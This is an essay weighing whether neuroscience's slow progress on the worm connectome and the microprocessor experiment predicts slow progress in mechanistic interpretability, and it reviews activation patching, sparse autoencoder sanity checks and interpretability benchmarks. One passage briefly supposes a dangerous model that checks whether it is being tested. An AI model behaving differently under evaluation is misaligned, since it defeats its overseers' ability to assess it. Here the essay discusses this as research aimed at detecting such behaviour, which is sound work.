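# Neuroscience's slow progress as a reason for pessimism about mechanistic interpretability

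## The argument, and what the worm's complete wiring diagram yielded

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number whose size sets how strongly one unit affects the next and whose sign sets whether it pushes that unit up or down. When the network processes an input, such as a sentence, its units take on values called activations. Training, rather than a designer, sets the weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

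Single units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activations that each stand for one concept or property. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. To check that a proposed feature or circuit matters, researchers change or disable it and see what happens to the output.

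The connectome, a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, is the nearest thing neuroscience has to a list of weights. Biologists published the best-known one in 1986, for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. They still cannot explain how the whole system produces the worm's behaviour, and some people take that as a bad sign for interpretability.

Their reasoning supplies a prior, an estimate of how likely something is before we see the direct evidence. We can estimate mechanistic interpretability's chance of success from how a similar field has fared, then revise the estimate as results arrive. If neuroscience is that similar field and has progressed slowly, the starting estimate is low. How low depends on how alike the two fields are and on what exactly the neuroscientists failed to do.

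### The argument and its authors

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from the worm is short:

1. Neuroscientists have had complete structural data on the worm's nervous system for decades, and the data did not bring them an understanding of it.
2. A model's weights are complete structural data too.
3. So access to a model's weights may not bring an understanding of the model.

The "may" is there because this is an argument by analogy. One worm is enough to show that structural data do not guarantee understanding, but applying that lesson to language models requires the worm's wiring diagram to be similar to a model's weights. Weights include the strength and sign of every connection. If the worm's diagram, though called complete, leaves those out, the conclusion has less support than it seems to.

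People also draw two different conclusions from the worm. The weaker one is that someone with access to all of a model's weights still has most of the work of understanding it left to do. Hardly anyone would deny that. The stronger one is that this work will go slowly, perhaps too slowly to help make AI systems safe. Someone could accept the first conclusion and still expect quick progress, because the second also requires some reason to think that the pace of neuroscience, which has its own tools and budgets, is a guide to the pace of interpretability.

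Park (2022) made the pessimists' case at length in *The Limited Upside of Interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The case rests on computational irreducibility, a property of systems whose future behaviour can be learned only by letting them run. Ecologists have ascribed this property to ecosystems. Park extends it to genomes, to brains and, plausibly, to very capable AI systems acting in a complicated environment. If he is right, reading an AI's internals in fine detail will not reveal how it would behave in unfamiliar circumstances, at least not with realistic amounts of time and computing power. Park offers the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the human brain, as a warning to the AI company Anthropic, which planned to interpret large models circuit by circuit. He puts the project's cost at $1.6 billion and notes that almost a thousand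 neuroscientists boycotted it.

In later comments, Park clarified that he expected useful findings to come at a rate that was "slow, not zero". He agreed with a commenter from neuroscience that the field advances decently for a science, but more slowly than AI safety would probably need if powerful systems arrive soon.

The Human Brain Project fits the theory of irreducibility less well than Park suggests. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts but not simulation, which goes through the steps one by one. Peter Dayan, the neuroscientist Park quotes, objected at the time that building a larger simulation was "radically premature". That sounds more like a complaint about missing knowledge than about a limit on prediction, and the same complaint comes up again with the worm.

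Park's post does not mention the worm. People seem to use the worm as an argument against interpretability mainly in forum threads and talks. In writing, they have mostly used it to judge the prospects of whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain into a computer. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's 2017 study of a microprocessor, which is also often used to argue against interpretability, is in print, but it tests neuroscientists' methods and not their data. The first premise therefore has to be judged on the neuroscience.

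### Forty years with the diagram

From the 1970s Sydney Brenner's group at Cambridge preserved worms, sliced them thinly and photographed the slices through an electron microscope. The resulting diagram, published in 1986, combined data from several worms and was incomplete. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, filled a major gap in the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the worm's belly, and removed inconsistencies. They judged that their version still lacked some chemical synapses and probably many gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which are hard to see in ordinary micrographs. Later reconstructions covered both sexes and added the muscles. The common claim that the worm's wiring has been fully known since 1986 is therefore slightly overstated, but the missing connections are not enough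 to account for the diagram's failure to explain the animal.

Simulation has been the usual test of whether anyone understands the worm's whole nervous system. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) ask for a model that reproduces the worm's behaviour under a range of conditions, stimuli and perturbations. They regard even that as a first step towards explaining it.

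A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk reviews the attempts to simulate the worm, none of which has succeeded. Teams in Oregon and Japan published plans for ambitious models in the late 1990s, but neither plan led to a working model. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head and did little else. The group did not know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration that took shape in 2011, set out to model the complete animal but has made no substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in the past ten years.

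David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned instead to stimulate neurons in living worms thousands of times and record what the rest of the network did. According to the LessWrong post *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021), he was 99.8% confident that a complete functional simulation would exist by January 2020. He left the project in 2012.

More recent models are better but still partial. A 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025) criticises it because it can only zigzag forwards and does not learn. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, September 2026) simulates the 279 neurons outside the throat that have known connections, treating each as a single electrical compartment. It still describes the exact relation between the worm's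 wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

These forty years are weaker evidence for the forecast of slow progress than they seem. Few people worked on simulating the worm, and they had little money; Dalrymple later said that a million dollars would have kept his project going. For most of the period, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching electrodes by hand, to about three cells at a time. Haspel and colleagues conclude that data were the limiting factor all along. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* describes the existing datasets as still too small for a whole-worm model and hard to combine because they come from different animals. This shortage should give optimists only limited comfort, because Dalrymple knew about it, planned to end it by intervening on every neuron, and was almost certain he would succeed, but he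 did not.

### Stimulating the neurons one by one

The broadest test of what the wiring predicts came from Princeton. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow more brightly when calcium, a sign of activity, rises inside them. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at a single neuron and filmed the rest of the head. Across 113 animals, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. They counted a pair as functionally connected only if the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test, and 1,310 of the measured pairs (6%) did. For many of the other pairs, they could not tell from the data whether the neurons were functionally connected.

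A functional connection in this sense covers every route from one neuron to another, including routes through intermediate cells, so a count of the synapses between the two would not be a fair prediction. The team instead ran a simulation with connection strengths from the connectome, signs estimated from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing, activating neurons and recording the responses. Anatomy helped somewhat, since pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly in the animal, and neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But when the team compared the predicted and measured sizes of the responses over all pairs, R² was below zero. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a prediction accounts for. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means that guessing the average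 response for every pair would have been more accurate.

Wrong guesses about the strength and sign of connections were an obvious possible cause, so the team fitted both to their own measurements, allowing only connections in the diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor. This is probably the worst result for the diagram, because the simulation poorly matched even the data used to set its missing numbers. Either the simulation's other assumptions were wrong, or signals were travelling by routes that are not in the diagram.

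To look for such routes, the team studied 18 mutant worms without a working *unc-31* gene. Besides signalling across synapses, neurons release neuropeptides and other chemicals from small packets called dense-core vesicles, and these chemicals drift through the surrounding fluid to cells that may have no synapse with the sender. The mutation impairs this release. Compared with normal worms, the mutants had a smaller proportion of functionally connected neuron pairs, and their responses matched the anatomy somewhat better.

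The neuron RID gives the clearest example. Its outgoing connections are few and weak, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces. In the rest of the data, 53 pairs of neurons passed both the test for a functional connection in normal worms and the test for its absence in mutants. Signals travelled about as fast between these pairs as between other pairs.

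Fifty-three is only about 4% of 1,310. Randi and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, because the search would miss pairs of neurons that communicate both by synapses and by drifting chemicals. But agreement with anatomy was also poor in the mutants, so signalling outside synapses cannot fully explain the mismatch. The simulation's assumptions about timing and nonlinearity may explain some of it, but not all. A large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse passed the test for having no functional connection, and that comparison does not involve a simulation.

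The team also immobilised the worms for the recordings, and the added genes made them sluggish even when free. They moved at average speeds of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. A crawling, feeding worm might well route its signals differently. Stimulating one neuron at a time also cannot reveal effects that occur only when two or more are stimulated together. Within these limits, the measured responses predicted the spontaneous activity of other immobilised worms better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did.

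### What wiring diagrams have explained

Biologists were arguing over the diagram's worth long before this. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* recounts a 2012 debate at Columbia University in which Anthony Movshon of New York University said that the connectome by itself "has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, replied to this line of criticism that scientists had learned much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours "through and with the connectome", and that her group starts from it in every experiment. Both claims can be true, because Movshon was talking about the diagram alone, while Bargmann was talking about using it together with experiments.

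Martin Chalfie's work in the 1980s combined the wiring diagram with experiments. A worm moves backwards when touched on the head and forwards when touched on the tail. Chalfie used the diagram and earlier findings to predict which interneurons (the cells that link sensory neurons to motor neurons) drive each movement. He then destroyed those cells with a laser, and the results confirmed his predictions.

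A touch reflex is a short path through the network, however, and less is known about the neurons further in. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, reports that the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron, or 57%, remain largely unknown. This is partly because most interneurons send signals to about as many classes of cell as they receive them from, so information spreads out as much as it converges and there is no obvious chain to follow. The gaps also reflect which experiments were possible. Researchers had good behavioural tests for navigation by smell and for social behaviour, and worked out circuits for those, but they know much less about the circuits behind sensors that face the inside of the body. Emmons uses the newer reconstructions to suggest functions for most of the neglected classes, but experiments are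 needed to find out how many of these suggestions are right.

The best results from connectomes so far have come from fruit flies. In October 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of a fly's brain, which has over 140,000 neurons, and Philip Shiu built a deliberately simplified model based on it. When Shiu activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, as happens in a real fly. Asterisk reports that other researchers have since used the model to predict neural patterns in taste, grooming and locomotion. The maps have also grown, and Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* now joins the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly.

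Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the fly's nerve cord, which controls the legs, and activated the neurons that carry commands to it from the brain. The strongest driver of rhythmic leg activity was DNg100, which biologists already knew as a command neuron for walking. They then pruned the simulated network to isolate a minimal rhythm-generating circuit of three interneurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory. Nobody had previously known the structure of such a circuit for walking in any animal.

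These results count because they identify particular neurons. A simulation that merely moves like the animal proves very little, as John Tuthill, who co-wrote the walking study, has helped to show. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked like a real fly, but its makers call it "biologically meaningless".

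The pessimists' first premise is therefore true of the worm as a whole but false of some of its parts. Researchers have used wiring diagrams to find the cells responsible for a touch reflex in the worm, and for feeding and walking in the fly. But the worm's wiring poorly predicts how strongly any given neuron in its head responds to another.

### What the diagram leaves out

An electron micrograph of a dead worm shows that two neurons meet at a synapse, but not whether the synapse excites or inhibits, as Varshney and colleagues pointed out in 2011. Modellers still assume this sign for each synapse. Sar and colleagues follow the usual convention, in which 26 neurons that release the transmitter GABA inhibit their partners and the others mostly excite theirs, because the electrical recordings that would settle the matter are lacking. They also checked their main findings against signs predicted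 from gene expression, but such predictions can mislead too. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, yet its overall effect is to excite AIY through a peptide.

The strength of a connection is no easier to determine. Modellers estimate it from the number or size of the synapses, but worms learn, apparently by changing the strengths of existing connections. Dalrymple compared the connectome to a circuit schematic with all the component symbols removed, leaving only the wires.

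The wiring diagram omits the chemicals that drift between cells, which can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. Eve Marder and others found this in the stomatogastric ganglion, a network of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Certain chemicals make a neuron from one rhythm-generating circuit change its tempo and join another. For the worm, *Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) proposes a model in which five layers of signalling combine and shift over time: electrical, synaptic, monoamine, neuropeptide and hormonal. The wiring diagram records only the electrical and synaptic connections.

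## The microprocessor experiment and the case for testing methods on known systems

The worm's wiring diagram has gaps, so neuroscientists might argue that perhaps they would understand the animal if they had all the data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested their field's methods on a system without such gaps, an old computer chip, which they analysed as neuroscientists analyse an animal's brain. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check every finding against the right answer, or ground truth.

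The idea for the microprocessor experiment came from Lazebnik's (2002) essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* Lazebnik complained that researchers in his field, who study how cells kill themselves, were publishing about 10,000 papers a year and seemed to understand their subject less and less. To find out whether their methods were at fault, he followed his high school mathematics teacher's rule of testing an approach on a problem whose solution is already known.

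Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find that the music stops without the aerial and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find apparently identical radios that need a piece of graphite instead, and the two would argue until someone discovered the switch that determines which part the radio uses. These methods could repair a radio with one burnt-out part, but they would probably fail if the adjustable parts were out of tune, because nothing in the parts' appearance or connections would reveal the fault. Lazebnik blamed biology's lack of a formal, quantitative language like the one engineers use in circuit diagrams. He invented these biologists and could choose their mistakes, but Jonas and Kording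 ran real analyses.

### The chip as an animal

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and reconstructed the connections among 3,510 transistors. Their simulation was accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording chose three, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as behaviours, like those of an animal in a neuroscience experiment. They could read the state of every transistor and wire at any moment and change anything in the simulation. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play for long, so each behaviour consisted of a game starting up without a player.

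Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding was the account of a processor that computer science undergraduates learn. A transistor is a switch. A few transistors make a logic gate, whose output of 1 or 0 depends on its inputs. Gates make up adders, which add binary numbers, and registers, which store them. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the contents of two registers, carries it out, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording asked whether each analysis brought them closer to understanding this hierarchy.

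### What the analyses found

The first analysis used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections, much as neuroscientists sort neurons. Some of the groups had recognisable roles, such as storing values in step with the chip's clock. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups reflected a mixture of local and wider wiring patterns, and they did not show how the processor carries out an instruction.

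Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by what it responds to. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the transistors' spike rates against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more at certain brightnesses. Neurons that did this might have been taken for brightness detectors, but Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors shown in their paper had no direct part in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

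Statistics over many transistors were no more informative. In a sample of 64, most pairs showed little or no correlation, which suggests that the transistors worked independently, yet a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how many would switch at the same time. Real neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, as brain scans do, they found rhythms that differed by region and looked remarkably like a brain's, although the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation.

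They then applied Granger causality to the regional averages. Under this method, one signal counts as influencing another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past allows. Some of the results were right, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. Someone who did not already know the design could not have told which results were right.

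The best results came from dimensionality reduction, which summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Jonas and Kording compared these patterns with 25 known signals in the chip. Two followed opposite phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of a processor, but identifying them reveals little about what it computes. Jonas and Kording also relied on what they already knew about the chip. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they needed the list of signals to recognise what the patterns represented.

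### Why the lesions misled

In a lesion study, a biologist disables part of an animal to see what it can no longer do. Interpretability researchers do the same to networks and call it ablation. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the chip never drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one, while 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

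It is tempting to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". A small invented example shows what is wrong with that. A one-bit adder handles one column of a binary sum. If both numbers have a 1 in that column, it writes 0 and sends a 1 along its carry line to the next column, just as we carry a ten in ordinary addition. Suppose that a lesion holds the carry line of the lowest column at 0, and that each of three games does one sum while starting up:

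| Game | Sum, with the binary in brackets | Does the lowest column carry? | Result after the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 2 = 3 (01 + 10 = 11) | No | 3 |
| B | 4 + 1 = 5 (100 + 001 = 101) | No | 5 |
| C | 1 + 1 = 2 (01 + 01 = 10) | Yes | 0 |

If game C uses the result to find its next instruction, it reads the wrong one and never draws a frame. Games A and B start normally. The experimenter therefore lists the carry line as specific to game C, although game A will need it as soon as a player's score goes from 1 to 2. Repeating the experiment would give the same wrong label, because the error comes from the sums the games happened to do. A better experiment would run a program that only adds. Trying all four pairs of bits in the lowest column would show that the lesion spoils the answer only for 1 + 1, which would readily suggest a carry. Jonas and Kording make much the same point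 when they say they could have learned more from their lesions if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation.

Anyone who disables part of a language model while testing it on a few kinds of prompt can make this mistake too.

### How much the failure shows

Jonas and Kording had complete data and could have done anything they wanted to the chip, so lack of access cannot explain why they learned so little. That is the study's main value to pessimists about interpretability. But Jonas and Kording made little use of their access. The only changes they made inside the chip were lesions, which disabled one transistor at a time. They ran commercial games rather than their own code, partly because neuroscientists cannot choose the program that an animal's brain runs. They also did not design new experiments around the patterns that matched the clock, as a working scientist would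 do next.

People designed the chip and students learn how it works, so it can be understood. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They thought it would have helped to have experiments that isolate one computation, analyses that look for hierarchy, and better theories. Someone who knew that processors contain adders, for example, could have looked for one.

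An obvious objection is that brains differ from chips. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, brains do much more in parallel, and they evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the 6502. Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences and warn against generalising too freely. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of component, few modules and no randomness. They see little reason to think that the same methods would give more meaningful results on a brain.

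That answer works better for some methods than for others. If a method relies on an assumption that is true of brains but false of chips, we learn little from its failure on a chip. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore prefers to test methods on artificial networks. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and the networks learn their tasks, so methods designed for brains are more likely to suit them. But the contrast between designed and trained systems doesn't support optimism about interpretability, because engineers divided the 6502 into named parts with separate jobs, and a trained network may have no such parts.

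Lindsay also disagrees with Jonas and Kording about ground truth. She thinks it is better not to know the answer beforehand, because researchers who know it may steer towards it and then credit the method for finding it. The six patterns in the chip seem a fair example. She wants researchers to use a method to form a hypothesis about the network, then test it with a new experiment. Work on artificial networks has already found that networks whose units respond more selectively sometimes perform worse, which casts doubt on a favourite tool of neuroscience, the study of what single cells respond to.

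Her proposal guards against wishful thinking, but it cannot show how much a method has missed, because that requires knowing what there was to find.

### Networks with a known circuit

A tool called Tracr can compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The compiled network contains a known circuit but looks nothing like a trained network, since most of its weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used such networks as templates for more natural ones. During training, they repeatedly copied activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. The output had to change as the program's would if the altered part stood for a step in the program, and stay the same if it stood for nothing.

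Gupta and colleagues made 86 of these networks and used 16 to compare five methods of finding circuits. A method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat one called subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, against circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. A faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients did badly, but they suspect that their training left the networks with unusually small gradients, which would make the test unfair to this method. The networks are tiny, and each performs a single task. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that a method will work there.

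*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one network whose true circuit is known. The network's task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Each method gives every connection a score, and the benchmark measures how well the scores separate the true circuit from the rest. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. The best method reached 0.81, while randomly assigned scores got 0.44. Activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run into another and see how far the output changes, got only 0.28 when applied to each connection in turn.

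This is surprising, because activation patching measures directly what several of the other methods only estimate. On GPT-2, an early language model whose true circuit nobody knows, it narrowly came first at finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour on the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its poor result on the known circuit. It is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when several change together. Neither reason obviously explains a score so far below 0.5, which means the method tended to rank the true connections below the others. The result comes from a single network, so the exact figure probably deserves little weight. Still, the lesions on the chip had the same weakness, because they also tested parts one at a time.

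In one of the benchmark's tasks, Mueller and colleagues tested whether two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. They ran a model on 17 + 25 and replaced the activations that might hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they had found the right activations, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best on the benchmark as a whole, produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at its best layer in Llama and 35% in Gemma. On school science questions, the same method located the model's chosen answer with 99% and 94% success. Because we don't know how the models add, it is hard to tell whether the scores for addition were low because the methods failed to find the carry or because the models add in some other way.

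Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field. In their comparison, however, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's individual neurons for locating concepts.

### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can also apply a method to a network that has learned nothing and see whether it still finds something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known brain-imaging result from 2009. Researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper describes a similar result in BERT, a language model, with random weights. After the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier could use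 its activations to tell, better than chance, whether a review was positive. The paper proposes also running every method on randomised copies of the network and counting only what the trained network adds. Twenty copies are enough for the usual 5% significance test.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, they had another language model describe it from examples and then use the description to tell correctly marked examples from wrongly marked ones. In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained original. The scores dropped to near chance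 only when they fed the model random noise in place of words.

So a feature can be easy to describe even if the network didn't learn it. Text has a structure of its own, and a random network may pass it on. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that the autoencoders found something more in the trained models, and one of their measurements suggests that they did. Features from the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while features from the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger in small models. Earlier studies had found clear differences between the two in networks with a single layer and in networks that process chess games.

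In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and set four types of autoencoder to look for the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features under the same conditions, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. But Heap and colleagues also used TopK, so it does not solve every problem.

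Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on ease of description (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and as well on changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

These results count less against sparse autoencoders than they seem to. The closest match came from autoencoders whose feature directions could move, as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. This allows a good deal of learning, since the learned component can be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues blame the usual tests,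 not sparse autoencoders as such. If a new type of autoencoder clearly beat the partly random versions, they would count that as better evidence that it had found real features.

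## The reply that artificial networks can be read and altered without limit

Biologists lacked the strengths and signs of the worm's connections, and Jonas and Kording made little use of their access to the chip. Optimists about interpretability reply that people who study artificial networks know the strength and sign of every connection and can run almost any experiment. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this case in a note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He admits to knowing little about neuroscience, but is struck by how much easier his own job is. He thinks anyone hoping for faster progress on networks should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", because brilliant neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain after decades of work.

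### Olah's six advantages

Researchers can record every unit in a network without noise, on as many inputs as they like, often millions. They can return to the same units if they need more data. They also have all the weights, so they can look up the sign and size of every connection, which modellers of the worm have to estimate.

The worm's neurons also influence each other through chemicals that bypass the wiring, whereas a language model's word scores depend only on its input, its weights and the activations in between. The worm's wiring diagram was therefore never as complete as a model's weights, and its failure to explain the worm cannot show that complete data would be insufficient. The chip is a better example for pessimists because the data on it were complete.

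Another advantage is that many units share their weights. In a network that processes images, copies of one unit apply the same weights to different parts of the picture, so someone who understands one copy understands them all. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. People can study all 1,000. Sharing weights helps less with language models, which reuse their weights at every position in a text but have far more of them. By 2022, the largest had hundreds of billions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, published that year, Olah expected interpreting a network to be at least as hard as working out what a large, complicated program does from its compiled code.

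Researchers can also design inputs to test what a unit responds to. A unit that is active for photographs of dogs might detect the whole head, an ear, or something that tends to appear near dogs. To find out which, researchers start with random noise and adjust it repeatedly to raise the unit's activation. Whatever appears in the final image raised the activation, so if only an eye appears, the unit probably detects eyes. Neuroscientists have tried this using an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain, but then part of the image may be there only because it excites that network.

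Artificial networks are also easier to alter than brains. Neuroscientists can use light to activate or silence neurons in living animals, but a network's users can set any unit to any value and rewrite single weights. In one of Olah's examples, researchers removed features from a game-playing network so that it could no longer detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills.

The last advantage Olah gives is that everyone can study the same network. Animals die and their neurons change, but unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars in every copy. Earlier work on InceptionV1 had found units that respond to curves at particular angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) checked that its copy of the network was identical, then used sparse autoencoders to find detectors for angles that the earlier work had missed. Having a shared network is less of an advantage over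 studying the worm than over studying mice or people, because biologists can find the worm's named neurons in every individual. The advantage also depends on access to the weights. Anthropic does not publish those of its Claude models, so outsiders cannot freely repeat its experiments on them.

Two commenters on Park's 2022 post added to the list. The commenter from neuroscience pointed out that researchers know a network's learning rule and training data, and can change a model, look at the result and try again within minutes. An animal experiment may require months of training mice, followed by noisy recordings from a tiny fraction of their neurons. The other commenter said that researchers can watch a network throughout its training, but conceded that the difficulty of understanding the brain is some evidence that interpretability will be intractable in the near future.

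That second commenter also answered Park's argument from irreducibility. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it works could predict that it will win. There might be similarly broad facts about a dangerous model, such as whether it checks if it is being tested. Park replied that researchers would need a lot of luck to find such facts quickly. He seems to have conceded part of his argument, because irreducibility was supposed to make the predictions impossible with any realistic effort, and needing luck only means that the facts are hard to find.

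### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is the most distinctive use of this access, because nobody can copy part of an animal's brain state from one moment into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. A language model scores every possible next word, and the measure here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The numbers in this example are invented.

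1. Run the model on the original prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The gap is 4, in favour of Paris.
2. Run it on an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The gap is −2, in favour of Rome.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the activations of one part of the model with those saved from the first run. The gap is now 2.5.

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

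(patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%.

Researchers repeat the third run for each part that interests them and compare the percentages. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, still uses the formula, but only for pairs of prompts whose starting scores differ by more than 0.5, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

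Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch only tests for the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so parts that deal with English or with locations in general will not show up. A part late in the network may also just pass on what earlier parts worked out. A score of 75% therefore does not mean that three quarters of what the model has learned about the Eiffel Tower is in the patched part. But a patch is much more precise than a lesion, which removes everything a part does.

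Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the altered run into the original one, to see what breaks the answer. Suppose the model needs both part A and part B to answer "Paris". Restoring A alone in the altered run doesn't bring the answer back, because B is still wrong, but corrupting either part in the original run ruins the answer. If either part is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing. Researchers who copy in only one direction can therefore miss parts that matter.

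The choice of altered prompt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on factual questions, corrupting a landmark's name with random noise gave peak effects two to five times as large as swapping it for another name. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states it does not normally enter, and they recommend swapping.

### What this access has achieved

The early successes were on small networks or small parts of larger ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used InceptionV1's weights to work out how it detects curves, then built a replacement with weights they chose by hand. The replacement units responded to curves of various angles and sizes much as the originals did.

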